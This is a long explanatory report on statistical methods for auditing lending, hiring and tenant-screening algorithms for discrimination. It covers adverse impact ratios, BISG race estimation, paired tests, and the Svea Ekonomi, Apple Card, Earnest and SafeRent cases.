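The simplest audit requires a list of decisions and the group each person belongs to. ProPublica built such a list for COMPAS from court and sheriff's records. Auditors of mortgage lending already have one, because a 1975 law makes US lenders disclose data on individual loans, including the applicant's race and ethnicity.

The auditor calculates the selection ratio from such a list. If a company's screening software advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50, or 0.76. Lenders call this the adverse impact ratio.

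The usual benchmark in American hiring is the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally regards a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this software would fail the test. But the guidelines allow exceptions both above and below 0.8, partly because the same ratio can mean very different things in small and large samples.

| Applicants of each sex | Men advanced | Women advanced | Ratio | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
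|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 19 | 0.76 | about 23% |
| 500 | 250 | 190 | 0.76 | about 0.01% |

Statisticians usually call a gap significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. In a big enough sample, a gap can be significant even if it passes the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8 between the groups' selection rates. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, selection rates of 50% and 48% give a ratio of 0.96, yet chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries. The EEOC can still treat such a gap as adverse impact if it matters in practice as well as statistically.

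The ratio has weaknesses that more data cannot fix. If a lender approves 95% of white and 85% of Black applicants, the ratio passes comfortably at 0.89, even though the lender refuses Black applicants three times as often. Under the guidelines, if the final result of a hiring process passes, federal agencies usually leave the separate stages alone, so a filter that removes too many women can go unnoticed when later interviews make up for it. A low ratio also does not show what caused a gap. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) that low approval rates may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness.

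The rule may not remain in effect. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines containing it are based on an unconstitutional reading of the employment statute. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts in November, effective January 2027, though the agency had not issued a final rule when the firm wrote.

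### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Outside mortgages, US law generally bars lenders from recording an applicant's race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe the usual workaround, which is to estimate it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to race *r* is

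P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ Σ [P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)]

The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to race *r*. The second is the share of all people of race *r* who live in that area. The sum runs over every race, so the probabilities add up to 1. Both terms come from census tables, as *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) explains.

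In a hypothetical example, 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a district holds 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.005% of its white population. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.40 × 0.0002 = 0.00008 for Black and 0.60 × 0.00005 = 0.00003 for white. Dividing 0.00008 by the total of 0.00011 gives a probability of about 73% that a person with that surname in that district is Black.

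The surname alone suggested that the applicant was white, but a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in this district. The district would still have more white residents than Black ones, about 10,000 to 8,000, because the country has roughly 200 million white and 40 million Black Americans. The auditor can label the applicant Black, the more likely race, or count the applicant as 0.73 of a Black person and 0.27 of a white one.

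BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Relatives who share a name and a neighbourhood break that assumption. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, found that the errors run in a consistent direction within subpopulations, so a larger sample will not cancel them out. BISG also relies on census data. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census often undercounts minority groups, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

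*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG has an error rate of 15.1% on Florida voters, but the errors are not spread evenly across racial groups. Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. It labelled 81% of all voters correctly but only 65% of Black voters, and it labelled 32% of Black voters as white. The 73.9% that the paper gives as the accuracy for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who had reported being Black (the positive predictive value).

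To see how mislabelling voters' race affects an audit, Xin and colleagues gave each voter the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same sex, age group and ZIP code. Premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for voters who stated they were Black than for those who stated they were white. Mislabelling should shrink that gap because it puts some white voters in the Black group and some Black voters in the white group, which brings the two averages closer. This effect alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71.

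However, the gap by estimated race was $3.42. The method tends to assign people the majority race of their ZIP code, so it makes more errors where one race predominates. ZIP code also affects the premium. A Black voter in a mostly white area with cheap insurance is likely to be counted as white, which makes the people still labelled Black seem to pay more. A 2024 study of small-business lending, cited in *STRATA*, found that proxy errors biased the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

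In 2015 Republican staff on a House committee called federal regulators' use of such estimates against car lenders "junk science". The North Carolina results are a good reason to distrust an exact dollar figure based on estimated race. But Black voters' premiums were higher by either measure, so the results don't show that the method produces false gaps.

### A regulator's examination

Federal financial regulators can send examiners to a lender's offices to look for discrimination even when nobody has complained, while the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about the testing that lenders do knowing they may be examined.

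A lender typically begins by ranking its models by how directly they affect customers. Staff then review the inputs. Some firms sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists and ban red inputs from their models. For models that approve or price loans, a separate team estimates applicants' race, usually with BISG, and compares outcomes by group. If the team finds a disparity, it searches for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the best.

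An examiner can see the inputs, the test results and the alternatives that the lender turned down, none of which appear in public records. But regulators have not said how large a gap between groups is too large, or how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow it. One interviewee had met modellers who insisted that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. At another institution, staff compare the model's predicted default rates for each group with past rates and regard the risk as low if they match. A model can therefore pass this check while reproducing any unfairness that contributed to the past rates.

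One engineer said that firms test mainly for race and sex because regulators seem satisfied with that, although the law protects more traits. Many lenders also withhold race data, and even the test results, from the people who build the models, for fear of disparate treatment. The builders may then learn that a model has failed but not why.

Examiners supervise lenders but not the companies that sell credit scores. The interviews took place before the new federal credit rule dropped disparate impact. Several interviewees said that fear of regulators was the main reason the work happened, so the practices they described may weaken as that fear fades.

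### Regression and its controls

Auditors usually use regression to test whether legitimate factors explain a gap between groups. They enter each applicant's group, the decision and the facts that might justify it, and the regression estimates the gap that remains between applicants who are alike on those facts. ProPublica used this kind of regression for its adjusted comparison of Black and white defendants.

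Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with little debt and 40% of those with heavy debt, whatever their race. If 75% of white and 50% of Black applicants have little debt, the approval rates are 70% and 60%. An auditor without data on debt will find a ten-point gap and may attribute it to race. Debt is an omitted variable in this analysis, and the gap disappears when the auditor controls for it.

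Suppose Black applicants owe more because lenders charged them higher interest in earlier years. Their debt is then partly a product of discrimination, and controlling for it hides some of the harm. The choice of fair controls can't be made from the data alone. In the North Carolina study, Black voters' premiums were $2.55 a month higher after adjusting for age and sex, and $1.74 higher after also adjusting for income, poverty and unemployment in their ZIP code. Someone who thinks past discrimination made those areas poor will not accept that the 81-cent difference is free of discrimination.

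Regression is even less reliable for finding bias in learned models. Coots and colleagues note that online lenders may use thousands of private inputs. Outsiders cannot control for them all. An insider who does will find that race has no effect, because a model that never received race cannot respond to it directly. The regression will show this even if the inputs act as proxies for race or the model misjudges one group's risk.

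Comparing default rates instead of approval rates can also mislead auditors. A lender might estimate default risk perfectly and refuse everyone above 10%. If its approved white applicants all have a 3% risk, while half of its approved Black applicants have a 3% risk and half have a 9% risk, the groups will default at rates of 3% and 6%. Both groups faced the same threshold, so the difference is not evidence that the lender favoured either one. Coots and colleagues therefore compared the profit on each group's loans.

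### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studies this problem, called selective labels, in which past decisions determine whose outcomes are known.

The error rates that auditors most want can't be calculated reliably from a bank's records, because the records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose a bank refuses 40 of 100 women and lends to the other 60, of whom 57 repay. If 10 of the refused women would have repaid, the bank wrongly refused 10 of 67 good borrowers, a false positive rate of 15%. If 30 would have repaid, the rate is 30 of 87, or 34%.

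Lenders use reject inference to guess the missing outcomes, but an audit that relies on those guesses inherits their errors. Reweighting the known cases to resemble the unknown ones often fails too, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. For example, if loan officers always refused applicants without a fixed address, the records contain no repayments by such applicants to reweight. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) adds that most methods for making models fairer have no way to handle missing outcomes. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and policing.

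### Paired applications

An auditor can invent comparable people instead of searching old records for them. In a paired test, the auditor sends two applications that differ in one trait and counts the replies to each. In their university lecture *AI Auditing*, Head and Metaxa trace the method to activists who visited housing providers in the 1940s to see whether the providers treated people of colour equally. Researchers later switched to post and then to email, which let them run far more tests.

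Two studies tested human decisions for racial bias. For the first, published in 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with CVs that had white-sounding or Black-sounding names. The CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The second, from 2017, found that Airbnb requests from guests with Black-sounding names were 16% less likely to be accepted.

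Auditors can detect unequal treatment only from pairs that get different answers. If an auditor sends out 400 pairs of applications, employers might call back only the white-named applicant in 40 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 20. If the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

Because the auditor controls everything else in the application, the test shows that the changed trait caused the difference, something a regression on old records can rarely do. Auditors are less certain what the trait meant to the person reading, because a name can suggest social class as well as race. The method also tests only the first stage of most decisions, since invented applicants can't attend interviews and have no credit file for a lender to check.

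With software, an auditor can alter real applications and submit them again. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) scores each applicant twice, the second time with protected traits and known proxies set to the values of the favoured group. If the decision changes, a human reviews it. The auditor only needs to be able to submit applications and read the scores.

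In tests on public data, not data from a working hiring system, checking the top 5% of decisions on Barach's list found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers chose decisions by group membership. Candidates counted as harmed if the same swap reversed their rejection, so the result shows that the list sorts decisions efficiently but does not independently prove discrimination. The test misses any proxy the auditor did not list. Even correcting all the flagged decisions did not raise the selection ratio to the legal standard, because the inputs that counted as merit were correlated with the protected traits.

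### Automated test accounts

Many websites show each visitor something different, so testing them takes many visitors. An auditor can write programs, known as sock puppets, that pose as users who differ in one trait, then record the prices, advertisements or job listings each one receives. A scraping audit is simpler and only sends a site many queries. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney compared the advertisements Google showed beside people's names and found that they were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name sounded Black.

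Auditors can test a site with programs that pose as users. They don't need the company's cooperation, and they can easily repeat the tests after the site changes. The tests show a system's outputs but not what caused them. Sweeney found that Google searches for names given mostly to Black people brought up ads suggesting an arrest record more often, which could have come from the advertiser's choices, Google's system or earlier users' clicks. A new account also lacks the years of browsing history that shape what a real person sees, and a company that detects the programs can block them. Some auditors recruit real users instead, but volunteers may not resemble the site's other users.

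### Inspecting the model, and who is allowed to

An auditor who has the model itself can run it on data about any person, real or invented, and measure how each input changes the score. Journalists did this with a model that Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. But an auditor also needs records of the people the model scores to find out how many in each group it flags, and has to learn whether staff follow the score to find out what happens to them.

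Operators often give auditors some of the information they need and withhold the rest. Coots and colleagues received every input to an online lender's model for about 80,000 loans, but not the lender's own risk score. They trained a substitute model on the same inputs and checked its calibration, so their calibration results are indirect evidence about the lender's model.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems over a decade in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Latin American governments alone have 234 documented algorithms. The paper comes from Eticas, which conducts such audits and would benefit from more demand for them, but its own reports on a national child-welfare model and a public job-matching system in Latin America have also never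 been published.

Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links residents' records in the Indian state of Telangana. It could not get access, so it published its methodology and human rights findings instead. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires worked without access to a model that predicted teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina. They reconstructed the model from its published description and found contaminated training data.

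It took a lawsuit to reveal how officials in Buenos Aires had used the city's face-recognition system for finding fugitives. Court-ordered experts found that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, but Head and Metaxa report that employers have published very few and that many of those lack important demographic data.

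## Credit and tenant scores: four cases and their outcomes

Lawyers and regulators have challenged several scores that lenders and landlords use, with different results. A Finnish tribunal ruled that a lender had discriminated. New York's financial regulator investigated a credit card and found no unlawful discrimination. In Massachusetts, companies settled two cases, one over student loans and one over a score for renters, without admitting wrongdoing.

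| Case | How it scored people | Result | Discrimination claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svea Ekonomi, Finland | Points based on group statistics | Tribunal ruling, 2018 | Proved |
| Apple Card, New York | Statistical underwriting model | Regulator's report, 2021 | Rejected after investigation |
| Earnest, Massachusetts | Scorecard with weights chosen by people, plus a fixed rule | Settlement with the state, 2025 | Alleged and denied |
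| SafeRent, Massachusetts | Secret formula using credit and eviction records | Class settlement, 2024 | Alleged, never tried |

The results depended partly on what each investigator could test. The Finnish authorities could change one trait of one applicant and see the decision change. New York's regulator compared large groups of applicants with similar finances. The Massachusetts attorney general had a lender's internal records but published no figures for the racial gap. The renters settled before a trial could test their evidence. Companies settle weak cases too, because trials are expensive and uncertain, so a settlement is poor evidence that an allegation was true.

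### Svea Ekonomi: points for sex, language and address

In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no payment defaults in Svea's own records or in the credit register. When he asked for a reason, the company first replied that it did not have to give one, then said it had relied on a statistical score.

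The man had no payment defaults on record, so the scoring system used his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. It calculated what percentage of each group had a poor credit record and gave more points to groups in which such records were rarer. Men therefore got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Svea did not ask about the man's income or look into his finances. The system was a points table built from population statistics, and accounts differ on whether it belonged to Svea or to an outside supplier.

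A single trait can decide such a case, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an applicant needs 100 points to get a loan. A man gets 20 for his sex, 25 for speaking Finnish, 20 for living in the countryside and 27 for his age, a total of 92, so he is refused. If women get 30 points for their sex and Swedish speakers get 35 for their language, a woman or a Swedish-speaking man who otherwise matched him would score 102 and get the loan.

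The investigation likewise found that, in the real case, the man would have received the credit if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish. Each comparison changed only one trait, as in a paired test. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman spent more than a year on the complaint, could not get the two sides to agree, and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

Svea argued that the law permits different treatment if the aim is acceptable and the means are proportionate. Its country manager, Pasi Väre, told the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset that place of residence was only one part of each applicant's overall assessment, that other lenders commonly used similar scoring, and that a lender must be free to decide whom it lends to.

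The tribunal ruled against the company in March 2018. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, go through its reasoning. The tribunal accepted that lenders exist to make a profit and may check whether applicants are creditworthy. But it held that the check must concern the applicant's own credit history, income and assets, and that a lender cannot rely solely on how other people with similar traits have behaved. It then considered the four traits:

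- Sex could not count at all, because EU law bars its use as an actuarial factor in financial services.
- Using mother tongue separated applicants along ethnic lines, and the tribunal saw no compelling argument for that.
- For place of residence, the company had not shown that an area's average revealed anything about one resident's ability to repay.
- Age was not justified here, though the tribunal thought it might be acceptable in assessing young applicants.

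The ruling did not depend on whether the statistics were accurate. AlgorithmWatch reports that men do default more often than women, so a score that gave men fewer points could be accurate on average and still discriminate in law. Calibration, which defenders of COMPAS relied on, is no defence to direct discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson make this point about British law, which closely resembles Finnish law. A real difference between groups does not excuse treating a member of one less favourably, apart from listed exceptions such as the use of age in pricing financial risk.

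The tribunal was less convincing when it suggested, as AlgorithmWatch reports, that not even statistical methods can link a person's address to their ability to repay. An area's default rate usually carries some information about the people who live there, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. Svea could have obtained much better evidence by asking about the man's income.

Finnish law also made the claim about his address easier to bring than it would have been in the United States. According to the financial regulator FIN-FSA (2020), Finland's Non-Discrimination Act covers "other personal characteristics" as well as the traits it lists. The US credit act has no such open category.

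The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a €100,000 fine that Svea would have to pay only if it did not change its policy within six months. *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, classifies the case as direct multiple discrimination, meaning discrimination on several grounds at once. Svea said it would appeal but never did, so the ruling is final.

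In a statement published by Equinet, the Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, called the tribunal's ruling the first legal decision about discrimination in automated lending and said that other creditors appeared to use similar scoring. In 2020 FIN-FSA recommended that all banks take account of the tribunal's interpretation, and added that a bank is responsible for its lending decisions even if it buys the scores from someone else. Banks may still use statistical methods, but only to supplement verified information about a customer's income and finances.

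Svea lost a separate case in 2019 under data-protection law. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a press release republished by the EU's data-protection board (EDPB), describes a complaint about an upper age limit on credit. The complainant was a different man, aged 83, according to the compliance website GDPR Register, which was retelling a newspaper report. The age limit was a fixed rule, so a good income or a clean record could not override it.

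Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman found the limit unacceptable because age alone does not describe a person's ability or willingness to pay. The Ombudsman also classed Svea's online credit decisions as automated decisions under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The Ombudsman ordered Svea to tell the complainant what logic the system used, what part it played in the refusal and what the consequences were. Svea also had to explain its system more clearly to other applicants. The order rested on credit-information and data-protection rules, so it is not a second finding of discrimination.

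### Apple Card: equal treatment of unequal credit files

The underwriting model for Apple Card, unlike Svea's points table, did not use sex. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur called the card sexist on Twitter. His credit limit was 20 times higher than his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share property. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar gap. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days.

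The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and used regression to analyse the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints.

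The department found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. No policy gave women lower limits, and the bank had a programme for checking that its model neither used prohibited traits nor produced a disparate impact. The bank also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department. It gave reasons that the department considered lawful, including credit scores, income, existing debts, missed payments and the share of available credit already in use.

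Credit bureaus keep a file on each person, not on each household, so lenders may offer different terms to spouses who share their finances. Many of the people who complained believed that such spouses were entitled to the same terms. Suppose a couple pays every bill from a joint account. The mortgage and two credit cards are in the husband's name. The wife has one card of her own and is an authorised user of one of his, which means that she can spend on it but is generally not liable for the debt. After ten years, his file shows a mortgage and two cards paid on time, while hers shows one card and an account to which lenders may give less weight. A lender whose model gives higher scores for a long and varied history will offer him a higher limit.

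Lenders may count income that an applicant can expect to share, and the Apple Card application asked for it, but neither a spouse's income nor a joint tax return shows how the applicant has managed their own debts. Apple Card also did not allow authorised users at the time, so couples who might otherwise have shared one account had to apply separately and could then compare their limits.

The department did criticise the bank for poor transparency. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they offer a low limit. The entrepreneur complained that a customer service agent could not explain the difference, and customers had to wait six months before asking for a review. The bank dropped the waiting period soon after the complaints, and the Apple Card website later explained which data it used. In June 2020 Apple and the bank also began a programme that told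 some refused applicants how to qualify. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

The regression compared women and men with similar credit files, so it could not detect unfairness in how men's and women's files came to differ. If couples more often put the mortgage in the husband's name, a lender that favours applicants with mortgages will on average favour men.

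The department makes much the same argument in its own report. It notes that women typically needed a man to co-sign a loan before the federal credit act of the 1970s. It also notes that payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans, are more common in many minority neighbourhoods. These lenders do not usually report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear in credit files, so the loans can hurt a borrower's credit record but usually don't improve it. Lenders may still lawfully consider credit history.

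Outsiders cannot check the regression either, because the department did not publish the full list of controls, the estimates or the unadjusted difference between women's and men's limits. The data covered only New York, which is not a community property state, so the couple whose complaint started the investigation would not have been in the sample. Comparing decisions also cannot show whether a model that ignores sex predicts repayment as accurately for women as for men.

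### Earnest: judging applicants by their college

Earnest, a US student-loan company, scored applicants on their own credit files and also on what other people from their college had done. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) attributes the alleged harm partly to artificial intelligence models. According to the full agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the model for refinancing student loans began as something simpler, a scorecard whose inputs and weights people chose based on what they thought would predict default.

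One of those inputs was the cohort default rate, which the US Department of Education publishes for each college to show how often its former students default on their loans. Earnest turned this rate into a subscore that raised or lowered the applicant's total score, and a higher total brought a better interest rate. The company used this input until September 13, 2017.

A college average can act as a proxy for race. Suppose the scorecard deducts 20 points from anyone whose college has a high default rate. If 60% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants attended such colleges, Black applicants lose 12 points on average and white applicants lose 6. The average penalty is twice as large for Black applicants even though the lender has no data on race.

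An applicant's college would still be a poor predictor of their race. If 20% of the applicants in this example are Black and the rest are white, only a third of those from high-default colleges are Black. An input can therefore disadvantage a group even if it poorly predicts who belongs to that group. White graduates of the same colleges lose the same 20 points, which is why the attorney general treated the matter as disparate impact.

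If a lender scores applicants by their college's default rate, two nurses with the same income and debts and no missed payments can get different results. The one who attended a college with a high default rate pays more interest or is refused. If Black students default more often because their families have less money to fall back on, a college's default rate will tend to rise with its share of Black students. Other families' lack of wealth then lowers each graduate's score. The Finnish tribunal had objected to the same kind of reasoning when Svea judged a man by the default rate where he lived.

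A lender could reply that the college's default rate helps predict repayment, perhaps because it reflects graduates' job prospects. Under the three-step test for disparate impact, the next question would be whether facts about the applicant, such as income and payment history, could serve the lender just as well. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for deciding whether its variables predicted default. Earnest stopped using the college's default rate years before the settlement. This suggests that the company could do business without the rate, but does not show that its predictions stayed equally accurate.

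According to the attorney general, the input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. The agreement gives no approval rates or prices by race, so readers cannot judge the size of the effect. The claim also rests on disparate impact, which is no longer recognised under the federal credit act following the 2026 federal credit rule.

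Until June 30, 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, which shows permanent residence in the United States. It refused them before they could submit a full application, without considering their income or payment record. The attorney general alleged that this rule created a risk of disparate outcomes by national origin, whereas the use of the college's default rate had produced an actual disparity.

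The complaint also covered decisions by Earnest's staff, who until 2018 could override the model without a written policy on exceptions. An underwriter could, for example, give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. Earnest later designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions, so the earlier choices could carry over into it. The attorney general alleged that the company never tested its models for disparate impact.

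Refused applicants had little chance of discovering the problem. US law entitles them to specific reasons, and Earnest's staff selected those reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational inputs, even though the models used them. If the right reason was missing, staff picked another one, so a person refused because of a college's default rate might have received a letter giving a different reason.

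Earnest paid $2.5 million to the state and agreed not to use the college's default rate or rank. It also agreed to drop the immigration rule if it was still in use, test its models and fixed rules every year, and report to the attorney general. It denied breaking the law and said it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation.

### SafeRent: a score that ignored housing vouchers

Landlords also use scores to screen applicants. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied to rent an apartment with a housing voucher, a federally funded subsidy that a local housing agency pays directly to the landlord. Hers covered about 69% of her rent. The building's management company, Metropolitan Management Group, refused her because her SafeRent Score was too low. She offered references from landlords and employers, but the company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not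 override the result.

Louis, Douglas and the Community Action Agency of Somerville's *Amended Complaint* (2022) describes SafeRent's score, which runs from 200 to 800 and uses credit history, including debts unrelated to renting, along with bankruptcies, overdue accounts and eviction records. SafeRent calls the tool "rules-based" but also claims to weight each factor by how well it predicts a tenant's performance, so it seems closer to a statistically derived points table than to a set of fixed rules. The weights are secret. Landlords cannot change the formula, but they can choose the minimum score, or a middle range in which they accept applicants on conditions such as a higher deposit.

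The first of the plaintiffs' two main claims was that credit records put Black and Hispanic renters at a disadvantage. They cited median credit scores in October 2021 of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. They added that lenders' credit scores predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a loan, which is different from predicting whether a tenant will pay the rent.

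However, those medians cover consumers in general. The people represented in the case all held housing vouchers and so had low incomes, and the racial gap among them could be smaller or larger than in the whole population. Proving the claim would have required comparing the SafeRent Scores of voucher holders of different races.

The second claim was that the formula ignored the voucher. In Massachusetts in 2021, the average voucher holder paid $423 a month towards rent and utilities, and the housing agency paid the landlord $1,159, or about 73% of the total. If a tenant without a voucher owes the full $1,582 and has a 20% chance of missing a payment, the landlord's expected loss that month is $316. For a voucher holder with the same chance of missing the $423 share, it is $85. The agency may also pay more if the tenant's income falls.

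If missed rent is the main risk, a score that ignores who pays most of the rent will overstate the danger of accepting a voucher holder. Landlords might also care about things that arithmetic does not cover. SafeRent advertised that tenants with high scores also take better care of the property and stay longer, and a voucher does not pay for every kind of damage or delay.

SafeRent's lawyers argued that the company only supplied a report and that landlords made the final decision, as Fortune (2024) reported. SafeRent also argued that the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, did not apply to it. The U.S. Department of Justice disagreed and filed a statement that the act can cover tenant-screening companies. The plaintiffs pointed out that SafeRent gave landlords an "approve" or "deny" result and that some landlords never saw the information behind it.

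In July 2023, Judge Kelley allowed the federal housing claims against both SafeRent and Metropolitan to go ahead (*Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, 2023). She dismissed the claims under a state consumer-protection law, according to the plaintiffs' law firm (Cohen Milstein, *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*). The ruling meant that a company that scores tenants can be liable under the Fair Housing Act even if it is not a landlord. It did not establish that SafeRent had discriminated, because a judge must assume that the alleged facts are true when deciding a motion to dismiss.

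The parties settled for $2.275 million, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts gave final approval on November 20, 2024. The court's *Final Approval Order* (2024) defines two groups of renters who had used vouchers and been refused housing in Massachusetts because of their scores. One group included people of any race, because state law also forbids discrimination by source of income, while the other included only Black and Hispanic renters. The order states that the settlement is not evidence that any of the allegations were true.

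For five years, SafeRent may not include scores or score-based recommendations in its reports on applicants with vouchers. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant does not receive a voucher. If SafeRent develops a new screening score, a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it. The settlement does not require SafeRent to change its existing formula. Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers were in neither settlement group, and SafeRent can continue to score them using their credit records.

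## Loan pricing by a model that cannot see race or gender

New York's regulator checked whether Apple Card gave women and men with similar credit files similar terms, but not whether they repaid equally well. In a December 2025 audit, Coots and colleagues examined repayment records for 79,251 personal loans that a US online lender made in 2019. Based on these records, they found that the lender had charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little.

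The loans ran for three years and had no collateral. Software approved and priced all of them, with no staff involved and no data on race or gender. The average annual percentage rate (APR), which combines interest and fees, was 19.6%, and 11.3% of borrowers defaulted.

### Testing prices by profit

The test goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work in the 1950s. If a lender sets each interest rate to match the borrower's risk, loans to every group should be about equally profitable. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably overcharged that group.

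Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, aims to earn 8% and recovers nothing from people who default. It must charge 20% interest to a borrower with a 10% risk of default, because 0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08. If the borrowers charged 20% include one group that defaults 8% of the time and another that defaults 12% of the time, the lender earns 10.4% on the first group and 5.6% on the second.

Borrowers repay personal loans in instalments, so the researchers measured profit by the internal rate of return. This is the annual rate at which the repayments, discounted to the day of the loan, add up to the amount lent. For example, if a borrower repays a $1,000 loan with $550 after one year and $605 after two, the return is 10%, because at that rate each payment is worth $500 on the day of the loan (550 ÷ 1.10 and 605 ÷ 1.21). If the second payment is only $525, the return is 5%. If the borrower never makes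 the second payment, the return is −45%.

Coots and colleagues pooled the payments from each group and calculated one return for each. If ten of the 100 borrowers in the example never make their second payment, the pool earns about 6.2%. Defaults like these are one reason loans at nearly 20% interest can return only 8% or 9%.

| Group | Default rate | Average APR | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
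| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers but paid about the same interest rate. Women defaulted less often than men, but their average interest rate was only a tenth of a percentage point lower. Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers on average, but the difference was too small to cover their more frequent defaults.

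The amounts per person are modest. The average loan to a woman was $9,418, and a borrower repaying in instalments owes, on average, about half the loan over its life. A return 0.8 percentage points higher than on men's loans therefore comes to roughly $110 over three years.

### Why default rates alone can mislead

Comparing default rates would be simpler but unreliable, because two groups can default at different rates even when they face the same threshold, as in the earlier example with rates of 3% and 6%.

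Equal default rates can also hide a double standard. Suppose a lender accepts white applicants with a default risk of up to 10% but Black applicants only up to 6%. Half of its white borrowers have a risk of 1% and half have 9%, while all its Black borrowers have a risk of 5%. Both groups default at 5%, even though the lender rejects Black applicants with the same 9% risk it accepts in white applicants.

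Economists call this problem inframarginality. The riskiest people a lender will accept, those at the margin, reveal its standard, but a default rate averages over everyone it accepted.

Comparing profits largely avoids the problem when the lender adjusts its prices to risk. In the one-year example, the lender charges 12.5% interest to borrowers with a 4% risk of default and 20% to borrowers with a 10% risk. If it has judged those risks correctly, it earns 8% on both groups.

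### Risk aversion and shopping around

That reasoning assumes that the lender wants the same return from every borrower, but this lender set higher target returns for riskier loans, as a risk-averse lender would. If Black borrowers and men had been unusually safe, the lower returns on their loans could have been intentional.

The records show that the lender's own targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, as was the share of money lent to them that it never recovered. These loans were less profitable than the others, which risk aversion cannot explain because it should have made them slightly more profitable.

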